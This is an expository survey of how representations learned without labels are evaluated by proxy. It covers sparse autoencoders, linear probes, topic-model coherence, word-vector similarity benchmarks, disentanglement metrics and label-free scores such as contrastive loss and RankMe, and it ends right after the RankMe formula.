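# Proxy evaluations for unsupervised representations and when they mislead

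## What a representation is and why it is judged by proxy

A proxy evaluation is a measurement used in place of one that nobody can make. Representations learned without labels are judged by proxy because there are no correct answers to compare them with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known directions so that they could check the results directly. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, a network meant to recover such directions, on this data. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data, a respectable result by the usual measure, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

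### Encoders trained without labels

A representation is the vector of numbers that a network, called the encoder, computes from an input. Later steps use this vector in place of the input. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder with 6.7 billion parameters that computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for each 16-by-16-pixel patch of an image, plus one more for the whole image. The aim was a single network that other people could build on, without training it further, to classify images, outline objects or estimate depth.

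The encoder was trained by self-supervised learning, which uses a task built from unlabelled data. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) call this the pretext task in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*. Most current image encoders use one of two kinds of pretext task.

Contrastive and self-distilling methods start from two altered copies of the same image, made by random cropping, recolouring and blurring, and train the encoder to give both copies similar vectors. In the contrastive version, the loss for a pair of copies with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ is

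−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the other vectors in the batch, and τ is a setting that sharpens or flattens the comparison. The loss is small when a copy lies much closer to its partner than to other images. Self-distilling methods drop the comparison with other images. A "student" network predicts the output of a "teacher" network on the other copy, and in most versions the teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. The asymmetry between the two networks matters: without it, both could satisfy the objective by giving every image the same vector, a failure called collapse.

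In masked reconstruction, the trainer hides a large part of the image, often about 70% of its patches, and the network predicts what is missing. It may predict the missing pixels themselves or the vectors that a teacher network computes for the missing patches. DINOv3 combines self-distillation for the whole image with masked prediction for the patches.

Neither objective includes a term for how the representation will later be used. If the alterations include recolouring, training pushes the encoder to discard colour, which does little harm when the task is telling dogs from cats but a lot when the task is telling ripe fruit from unripe. So people measure the trained encoder another way, most often with a linear probe.

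A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on frozen representations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it under that name and compared it to a thermometer, since it takes a reading without disturbing the network. The evaluator runs labelled examples through the encoder, collects the vectors h, and fits

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

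which turns each vector into a probability for every class. Only W and b change in training. The accuracy on examples held back from training is the score. Fitting W and b is a convex problem, meaning that it has no false minima for the optimiser to get stuck in, so in principle the result depends on the vectors and labels alone.

The evaluator still has choices to make, starting with where in the network to probe. Evaluators usually probe the final output, but in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probes and found that in image encoders the best location beat the final output by as much as 10 percentage points.

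### Sparse autoencoders

In a language model, the representation researchers study is usually an activation vector, the model's internal state at one layer while it processes one piece of a text. They mostly want to know what the vector contains. Reading it one coordinate at a time works badly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The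 overlap causes interference, since a reading along one direction also picks up some of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results carry over to full-sized models.

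A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the basic form given by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, it has two steps and a loss:

z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D z + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder computes one number for each latent, or unit, of the autoencoder, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction, a column of W_D, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents' values, weighted by λ.

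L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Designers want to keep it small, but a count has no useful gradient for training, so the basic loss penalises the sum of the latents' values instead. Some later designs fix the count directly, for instance by keeping only the k largest values. The dictionaries are large. For a 2-billion-parameter model whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 between 80 and 320.

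A case small enough to do by hand comes from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, who place three features in a plane, 120° apart. Their directions are

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

Suppose an autoencoder has found exactly these, and its encoder takes the dot product of the input with each one, with no biases. Let only the first feature be active, with value 1, so that x = (1, 0). The dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the two negative values, which are pure interference, and the decoder returns 1 × (1, 0), a perfect reconstruction with one latent active.

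Now suppose the first two features are active together. The input is w₁ + w₂ = (0.5, 0.866), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The correct two latents fire, but at half their proper strength, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.433). The squared error is 0.25, compared with the input's squared length of 1.

Another dictionary is wrong in every entry because its three directions are turned by 60°, so that each falls midway between two true ones. The input (0.5, 0.866) lies exactly along one of the turned directions, and a single latent reproduces it without error. But an input with only one true feature falls between two dictionary entries and is reconstructed with an error of 0.25. Which dictionary scores better therefore depends on how often the features occur together. The last line of the table is for a mix in which 60% of inputs contain a pair and 40% a single feature, with all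 pairs equally common and all singles equally common.

| Input | True directions | Directions turned by 60° |
|---|---|---|
| One feature active | error 0, one latent | error 0.25, two latents |
| Two features active | error 0.25, two latents | error 0, one latent |
| 60% pairs, 40% singles | 85% of variance explained, L0 = 1.6 | 90% of variance explained, L0 = 1.4 |

The wrong dictionary scores better on both reconstruction and sparsity. Its training loss is also lower, because the penalty term is the same for both dictionaries. When pairs appear in fewer than half of the inputs, the true directions score better, which is why the method relies on features being rare. But concepts that usually occur together are fairly common in language, and an evaluator can't tell from the two scores which situation applies.

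### Why the target is out of reach

With labelled examples, anyone can measure how well an image encoder's representation supports one task, but nobody can run all the tasks that future users will bring. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the standard tests as proxies for those unobserved tasks.

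Sparse autoencoders are harder still to evaluate, because the true features of a language model are unknown and there is no direct way to tell how well an autoencoder has learned them (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). Even the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features rather than a feature itself. The second, any property that humans can understand, excludes properties that a model has discovered and people have not. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular. It also doesn't help an evaluator who has only the smaller network. Evaluators can avoid these problems by using artificial data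 with features fixed in advance, but they must then assume that real activations are built the same way.

### Three targets

People who say that a representation is "good" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

One is usefulness for a particular task, meaning performance on that task given a certain number of labels and a certain amount of further training. It doesn't depend on whether a human can make sense of the vector.

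Another is whether the vector carries some fact about the input at all. Alain and Bengio show how this differs from usefulness by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of raw computer data for the same lion. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would warn a person in time to run. Processing cannot add information about the input, so a network's late layers never contain more of it than the early ones. Yet in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, probe error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, because the later layers had put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

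A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues give an exact example in which two independent features, each active with probability p, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear probe explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Applying ReLU to h and −h recovers both features except when they are active at once, and explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p = 1%.

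The third target is recovering the units that the model itself uses, which requires more than finding information that an outsider can extract. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's "use criterion", under which a system represents something only if it uses the information its internal state carries to perform the task. Shi and colleagues describe neurons that detect French text in language models of several sizes. Disabling one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Both neurons detected French well, but in the larger model this indicated very little about how much the computation depended on the neuron.

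An autoencoder can also fail to isolate information that is present in a model. In a chess experiment from the same survey, linear probes on a model trained on game transcripts identified properties of the board with a score of 0.98, while the latents of the best sparse autoencoders reached 0.48. A successful probe ranks near the bottom of the six-step scale that Shi and colleagues use to grade claims about features, which runs from "some decoder can detect it" up to an account of the computation that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

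### How a proxy misleads

A proxy can rank representations in the wrong order. During the training of DINOv3, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose from start to finish. Performance at segmentation, which means assigning every part of an image to an object, began to fall after about 200,000 steps, and in the largest model it ended below its early level. Both measurements were sound, but someone choosing a version of the encoder by its probe accuracy would have picked a late one, which was worse at segmentation than earlier versions.

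A proxy score can also fail to separate a trained object from a random one. Alain and Bengio found that on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a 2% probe error on MNIST is not evidence that a network has learned anything. To catch this problem, an evaluator can score a null baseline, a deliberately random or untrained version of the object, in the same way. Few sparse autoencoder scores have clearly separated trained autoencoders from such baselines. One of these scores, automated interpretability, measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it fires. When Korznikov and colleagues held parts of their autoencoders at or near random starting values, this score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

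Proxy scores can also be noisy. Chanin evaluated one fixed autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed. On one benchmark score, which averaged 0.094, two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be credible at the 95% level. Other scores were at least ten times steadier. A published gap of 0.02 may therefore be credible on some benchmarks but not others, so the noise has to be measured for each score.

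A proxy may track its target well until people start to select on it. This is Goodhart's law, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several mechanisms behind it. The mildest is regression. If the score is the target plus luck, the top scorer has probably been lucky, so its target value is probably lower than its score. A worse mechanism appears under strong selection, which can reach cases unlike any in which the correlation was observed, often without warning. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) makes the distinction exact by writing the goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the proxy and ξ the discrepancy, and studying the expected value of G among cases where M exceeds an ever higher threshold. In the benign case the goal keeps improving although the proxy stops being informative, while in the strong case the goal gets worse as the proxy rises.

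Sparse autoencoders are vulnerable to this problem because most new designs have been adopted for better reconstruction at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, if nothing else counted, an autoencoder of unlimited width could succeed by keeping a separate latent for every activation vector it might meet. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its dictionary would be a list of the inputs.

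## Stating what the representation is for: topic models, word vectors and disentanglement

An evaluator should write down what a representation is for before choosing a score for it. Researchers working on topic models, word vectors and disentangled representations mostly adopted a convenient score, relied on it for years, and only then compared it with the intended use. In all three fields, at least one popular score turned out to be a poor guide to that use.

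### Topic models

A topic model represents a document as a mixture of a fixed number of topics, such as 70% medicine and 30% taxation. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The model learns the topics and their proportions from unlabelled text, and a person then reads each topic's most probable words and gives it a name such as "medicine". Social scientists and historians use topic models mainly to find categories in collections too large to read.

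For a long time the usual score was held-out likelihood, the probability that a trained model gives to documents outside its training set. For a word w in a document d, that probability is

p(w | d) = Σₖ p(w | topic k) · p(topic k | d)

If "hospital" has a probability of 0.01 under medicine and 0.001 under taxation, its probability in the document above is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0073. The score is the average logarithm of this probability over the words that actually occur. It measures how well the model predicts words, much as an image encoder's training loss measures success at its pretext task, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone could name the topics.

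*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) presented two tests of whether people could make sense of the topics. In word intrusion, a person sees a topic's five most probable words mixed with one word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and picks the odd one out. With "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the topic has no theme, people guess. The score is the share of people who find the intruder.

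Topic intrusion instead tests the topic proportions that the model assigns to a document. A person reads the document's title and opening sentences, then picks the topic that doesn't belong from a set of four. Three have high proportions in the model's output for that document, and the fourth, the intruder, has a low one. A correct choice scores 0. A wrong choice scores the logarithm of the intruder's proportion divided by the chosen topic's proportion. For example, choosing a topic with a 20% share when the intruder has 1% scores log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.

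Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid online workers did each task. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, had the best held-out likelihood in three of the six comparisons and was best in five on a related measure, how highly a model ranks the words that occur. Its topics did worst with the human judges. Across the fitted models, those with higher likelihood tended to score lower on word intrusion.

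That trend is based on only nine fitted models per corpus, and their likelihoods were close together. On the newspaper articles, the typical probability of a word ranged from about 1 in 1,540 to 1 in 1,390. The correlated model's poor result may also be partly due to the test, since an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot. So the study is good evidence that likelihood can't be used as a proxy for interpretability, but weaker evidence that raising likelihood makes topics worse.

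Developers replaced likelihood with automated coherence, which measures how often a topic's top words occur near one another in a reference corpus. The most common version is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words a and b it is

NPMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] / −log P(a, b)

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding both in the same short stretch of text, usually ten words. A topic's score combines all the pairs among its top words. Words that meet only by chance score 0. Two words that each appear in 1% of stretches, and together in 0.5%, score 0.74. Two words that never appear apart score 1, however rare they are.

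Human studies had supported NPMI, but for older models. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 papers that proposed neural topic models, all of which claimed better coherence, and found no human evaluation in any of them. They then trained one older model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), and two neural ones, and collected judgements from at least 15 people per topic. The neural model D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI. People correctly identified intruders more often in D-VAE's topics but gave LDA's topics higher ratings.

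Across individual topics, the rank correlation between automated coherence and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the human task, the coherence measure and the reference corpus. These correlations are too weak for choosing between models. When Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics and compared them, between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI corresponded to no meaningful difference in human scores. For the best alternative measure, the figure was 19%.

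Rare words explain part of the gap. A D-VAE topic of stock-market abbreviations ("inc 6mo earns otc rev qtr") had an NPMI of 0.56 and an average human rating of 1.6 out of 3. Another, "medicaid medicare hospitals welfare uninsured patients", had an NPMI of 0.13 and a rating of 2.8. But the human tests have a similar weakness. Only 23% of people found the intruder in an LDA topic that began "bedroom room bath taxes", although those words identify the newspaper's property listings, which are a good category for someone sorting its articles.

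*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on that kind of sorting. An annotator reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic, names the category, and then judges how well seven other documents fit it. The topic scores well if these judgements agree with how much of each document the model assigns to the topic. The test covered three models on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills, with eight topics per model on each dataset. A 20-year-old implementation of LDA did at least as well as the two newer models. NPMI had essentially no relation to the human results, with Kendall's τ (a rank correlation that also runs from −1 to 1) between −0.18 and 0.01.

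The same study also used language models as annotators. The best model for each combination of data and task ranked topics with a τ of 0.30 to 0.51 against people, though no one model was best throughout. A single human, compared with the average of the others, reached 0.09 to 0.41. A good language model can therefore replace one annotator, but one annotator is not a reliable guide to which topics are better. A single judge also can't show disagreement among several people, which is another sign of a bad topic.

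Language models are now commonly used as judges in this field, often to run the older tests. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) uses one for word intrusion and for rating keywords, alongside NPMI. Word intrusion and keyword rating use only a topic's top words, so they don't test how documents are assigned to topics. *Document Topic Alignment Metrics for Evaluating Topic Models* (2026) scores that assignment directly, and its basic score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of 100 document–topic pairs. This is encouraging, but the ratings were of single pairs, and a comparison of whole models could give a different result.

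NPMI does no better as a guide to how many topics to fit. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) used artificial collections with ten true topics. NPMI peaked at ten when the topics were clearly separate, but when they overlapped, it was generally higher for models with fewer topics.

### Word vectors

A word vector represents a word by numbers learned from the words that appear near it. The standard test uses a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. In WordSim-353, a well-known list, "money" and "cash" have a rating of 9.15 out of 10. The evaluator computes the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors and reports the rank correlation between these similarities and the human ratings. The other familiar test uses analogies, such as checking whether the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is closest to the vector for "queen".

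*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) collected the objections to these tests. The people who rated WordSim-353 gave "cup" and "coffee" a higher score than "car" and "train", although cups and coffee are related but not similar. The test therefore penalises a model that places "cup" and "coffee" far apart. The word lists are short, averaging 781 pairs, and have no separate tuning set, so developers tune on the test data. Earlier studies had found no strong correlation between similarity scores and performance at parsing, text classification or sentiment analysis. The objections also apply to analogy tests, because solving an analogy by vector arithmetic amounts to adding and subtracting similarities.

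Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, ran a small experiment to measure how scores on eight word-similarity lists relate to performance on other tasks. They trained nine sets of vectors on 3.8 billion words of text, varying only the number of neighbouring words that count as context (the window), from 1 to 30. They then fed the frozen vectors to a simple network that tagged parts of speech, divided sentences into phrases, or found names. The table gives the rank correlations between scores on four of the lists and performance on these three tasks.

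| Similarity list | Phrases | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| MEN | −0.98 | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Scores on six of the eight lists correlated negatively with scores on all three tasks, so choosing a set of vectors at random would have been better than choosing by any of those six. As the window grew from 1 to 30, the WordSim-353 score rose from 0.62 to 0.70, while the score for dividing sentences into phrases fell from 0.91 to 0.86.

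Chiu and colleagues trace this to two meanings of "similar". A wide window groups words by subject, so "discovers" ends up near "telescope". A narrow window groups words by grammatical role, which is what a tagger needs. Most lists give high scores to words that share a subject, but SimLex-999 raters were told to score such pairs low unless the words mean nearly the same thing. Because window size alone drove every difference, the near-perfect correlations don't show that SimLex-999 would correctly rank vectors from different training methods. They also don't show that it would suit a task in which subject matters more than grammar.

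Current text-embedding models, which compute one vector for a whole sentence or document, face a similar mismatch. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that a sentence-similarity test compares two texts of the same type, while retrieval matches a short query with a long document. *MTEB* (2022), a widely used benchmark, includes both. One model it tested scored 80.8 out of 100 on SICK-R, a similarity dataset, and 29.6 on SciFact, a retrieval dataset. Another scored 69.6 on SICK-R and 74.7 on SciFact. These two models are an extreme case, but *Just Rank* (2022) also concludes, from more than 60 models and ten tasks, that similarity tests are a poor standard. The test it proposes instead checks only whether a text's closest matches rank near the top, which is more like what a search engine does.

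Training can make a model good at finding translations but weaker at judging sentence similarity, or the reverse. The model in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020), which was trained to match sentences with their translations, scored 72.8 on a similarity benchmark where an earlier model scored 79.2. This is probably because translation pairs teach a model to detect equal meaning but not degrees of overlap. A rival model that did well on similarity was worse at finding translations.

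The split persists in 2026. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) ranks 36 models and finds that general-purpose language models lead dedicated embedding models on retrieval but show no significant difference from them on sentence similarity, so testing only similarity would have missed the lead. The top model overall, a Gemini Pro model, ranked below ten embedding models on classification. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a Portuguese benchmark, compared how 22 tasks rank 93 models. One retrieval task and the reranking task built from the same data agreed almost perfectly, at 0.97, while clustering tasks agreed least with the rest. A score on one task can therefore stand in for a score on another when the tasks are closely related, but an average over all tasks may not reflect how anyone uses the models.

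### Disentanglement

A representation is disentangled if each underlying factor of the data has its own part of the vector. For pictures of simple objects, one number would vary with the object's colour, another with its size and another with its position. Researchers expected such representations to be easier to interpret and expected later tasks to need fewer labelled examples. They came to treat disentanglement as the goal and mostly assumed these benefits.

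Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, first proved that unlabelled data alone cannot reveal the factors. Suppose two independent factors z₁ and z₂ determine every image, and both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new quantities are also independent, follow the same bell curve and determine every image just as well. But changing z₁ alone changes both u and v. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell which pair is real. Locatello and colleagues showed that such mixtures exist for any two or more independent continuous factors, not only those that follow a bell curve. A learning method can still succeed, but only if its built-in assumptions match how the data arose. Sparse autoencoders depend on one such assumption, that few features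 are active at once.

Locatello and colleagues tested whether the inductive biases of existing methods were good enough. All six methods used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few random values and reconstruct the image from them, with an added penalty meant to make those values independent. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets with known factors, and scored each model with six disentanglement metrics. One metric, the mutual information gap, takes the two coordinates that carry the most information about each factor and reports how much more the first carries than the second.

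The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which often let a run with a bad setting beat a run with a good one.

Every metric needed the true factors, so a practitioner without labels would have to choose a model some other way. Locatello and colleagues tried reconstruction error, the training objective and two other label-free scores, and found no consistent relation with disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on a labelled data set and transferring them. The chosen setting did at least as well as a random model in 80.7% of trials when the data set and metric stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9% when the metric changed too, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

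Even the penalty could mislead, because it acts on random samples from the encoder's output, while people use the average output as the representation. With most methods, a stronger penalty made the samples less correlated but the averages more correlated.

To test whether disentanglement helps classifiers learn from fewer labels, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each representation, and divided their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled representations did not reliably have a higher ratio. Locatello and colleagues warned that few of their models were well disentangled, and that predicting single factors is about the simplest possible task.

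van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, replied with a harder task. Two of Locatello's team took part. The task resembles the puzzles in some intelligence tests: eight panels of a three-by-three grid follow a rule, and the solver picks the ninth from six candidates. The researchers trained 360 encoders without labels and 3,600 puzzle-solving networks on top of them.

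Early in training, solvers did better with encoders that had higher disentanglement scores. The relation was strong for two metrics that vary one factor at a time or hold one fixed, and fairly weak for the mutual information gap. It had largely disappeared by the end of training, when reconstruction error was the better predictor. This makes sense because a solver with enough examples can separate the factors itself but can't recover information that the encoder has lost. The benefit was clearest in the first 20,000 steps, but at 32 puzzles a step, even this early stage used 640,000 labelled puzzles.

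Later work supports the finding. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) trained encoders on pairs of images that share some factors, which gives the learner a little of the information that the impossibility proof shows is missing. The reconstruction loss from this training identified good encoders for the puzzles, but again only when examples were few. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), several studies give mixed or limited evidence that disentanglement also helps with new combinations of familiar factors.

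### Writing down the target

A usable statement of the target needs five entries. With them, an evaluator can ask whether a score measures what it is supposed to, a property psychologists call construct validity.

- **User.** Who will work with the representation, and will that person read its parts or only feed it to another program?
- **Task.** What will the user do with it? "Search" and "sentence similarity" are different tasks even if both use cosine similarity.
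- **Allowed adaptation.** May the user train a classifier on the frozen vectors, train a larger network on them, or change the encoder itself?
- **Data.** What inputs will the user have, and how many labelled examples?
- **Decision.** What will someone do differently because of the score?

The table fills these in for two of the cases above.

| Entry | Topics in legislation | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
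| User | A political scientist who reads the topics | An engineer who never looks at the vectors |
| Task | Name categories and assign bills to them | Pick the panel that completes a grid |
| Allowed adaptation | None beyond naming the topics | A new network trained on frozen vectors |
| Data | Summaries of US bills, no labels | Images of simple shapes, up to 640,000 labelled puzzles |
| Decision | Which of three topic models to use | Which of 360 encoders to keep |

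The last entry also determines how accurate the proxy has to be. Picking the best of 360 encoders requires a score that ranks the good ones correctly, but a much rougher score is enough to discard the worst half. Reconstruction error was such a score in the puzzle experiment, where lower error was associated with better solvers mainly among the weaker half of the models.

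## Scores that need no labels: training loss, effective rank and intrinsic dimension

An evaluator without labels can look at the training loss. In the puzzle experiment, reconstruction error was enough to identify the weaker encoders. The evaluator can also measure how the encoder's output vectors are spread through space. Both methods take little computation and matter most in fields where labelling takes an expert's time.

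### Contrastive loss

The usual argument for trusting the contrastive loss comes from information theory. The mutual information of X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. If X and Y are the vectors for two copies of an image, K is the number of pairs in a batch of independent images, and L is the contrastive loss, then on average

I(X; Y) ≥ log K − L

A low loss therefore guarantees that the two vectors share a lot of information. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested whether this makes the vectors useful. They cut MNIST digits into top and bottom halves and trained encoders to maximise estimates of the mutual information between the halves. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the digit from the top half's vector. The classifier was right about 85% of the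 time when given raw pixels instead of the vector.

Some of the encoders were invertible, so they lost no information and the true mutual information was at its maximum whatever their weights. Classification accuracy still rose during ordinary training, but it fell below 85% when Tschannen and colleagues trained an invertible encoder to make classification hard.

Tighter estimates didn't help either. Each estimate uses a critic, a function that scores how well two vectors match. For one of the study's two estimates, a small neural network critic gave a tighter bound than a simple product of the two vectors, but encoders trained with it barely beat raw pixels. The simple product gave the best accuracy. When the researchers held the estimate at the same value for two encoder designs, a convolutional network clearly beat a fully connected one, although both reached about 94% accuracy when trained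 with labels.

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a case in which the loss fails completely. Each input is a list of entries equal to +1 or −1, and its label depends only on the first few. An altered copy keeps those few and shrinks the rest by a random factor. This alteration seems ideal because it changes only entries that don't affect the label.

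| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, bad | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74% |
| Same network, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 90% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Both constructed encoders reach the lowest possible loss, yet one has perfect accuracy and the other is no more accurate than chance. Among the three trained encoders, the one with the highest loss was the most accurate.

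The bad encoder exists because shrinking an entry doesn't change its sign, so every copy still identifies its original. The loss depends only on how similar the copies' vectors are to one another, not on which input has which vector. If a good encoder's vectors are shuffled among the inputs at random, with all the copies of an input kept together, the loss stays the same but the classes are mixed up, and a linear classifier can only guess. Saunshi and colleagues proved a version of this for any data in which copies of different inputs never coincide, provided the vectors have few dimensions compared with the number of inputs.

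Photographs come close to meeting that condition. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network matched an altered copy to its original among 5,000 pictures of the same class more than 99.5% of the time. Contrastive training works anyway, probably because ordinary networks don't easily learn a shuffled encoder. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) showed that a network of limited capacity recovers only the groupings that suit its architecture. According to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), when the altered copies are not diverse enough, no amount of data lets the contrastive objective recover the structure behind the data unless the architecture supplies the missing constraint.

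The same loss can therefore come with different accuracy in different networks. With the standard alterations on CIFAR-10, a convolutional ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer showed much the same relation between loss and accuracy. Saunshi and colleagues then added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image, enough to identify it. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to chance, while the ResNet still classified well.

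### Reconstruction loss

Pixel reconstruction has a different weakness, because the directions in pixel space along which images vary most can be less useful for classification than those along which they vary least. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) tested this by training classifiers on images that kept only some of the directions. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, classifiers reached 45% accuracy with the highest-variance directions, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the lowest-variance directions, which explained only 20%.

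An encoder can therefore reach a low pixel error while missing much of what a classifier needs. It also learns the useful part last, because training fits the high-variance directions exponentially faster. This is why accuracy can keep improving long after the reconstructions look good.

Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of autoencoders on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The better encoder in each pair was trained with labels, so the experiment shows that good and bad encoders can have the same error, but not how often training without labels produces both.

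The mismatch grew with image resolution, the number of classes and the amount of background. For images with no background, reconstruction and classification needed mostly the same directions. That may be why reconstruction error did well in the puzzle experiment, which used simple shapes. Hiding patches of the image also reduces the mismatch, but the best patch size varies with the dataset, and an evaluator can't find it without labels. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations instead of pixels, so we would need separate evidence that their reconstruction error is a good proxy.

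### A loss that tracks accuracy

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, report a training loss that does follow probe accuracy. It has two terms:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × distance from a Gaussian

The prediction error is small when all the copies of an image have nearly the same vector. To prevent collapse, the other term compares the distribution of all the vectors with an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. It projects the vectors onto random lines and tests the distribution along each. A theoretical reason for choosing an isotropic Gaussian is that, for a fixed total variance, uneven spread makes a linear probe's estimates more variable.

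The researchers varied the learning rate, the length of training, λ and other settings. Lower loss went with higher probe accuracy, and the rank correlation between the two was about 0.85 in magnitude. Dividing the loss by λ^0.4 raised this to nearly 0.99.

Some correction makes sense, because runs with different λ minimise different sums and their raw losses are not directly comparable. But the exponent 0.4 is the value that gave the best agreement with labelled accuracy, so someone with a new, unlabelled dataset would have to assume that it carries over. The figure of 0.85 doesn't depend on that assumption. Both figures apply only to comparisons among LeJEPA runs. The shuffling argument still holds, since neither term depends on which image has which vector. The correlation therefore describes the encoders that ordinary training produces, and a low loss doesn't guarantee a good encoder.

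### Effective rank and its relatives

**RankMe.** Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed counting how many directions the vectors effectively fill. The evaluator stacks the vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which measure how far the cloud extends along each of its perpendicular axes. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pₖ, and the score is the exponential of the shares' entropy:

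RankMe = exp( −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ )

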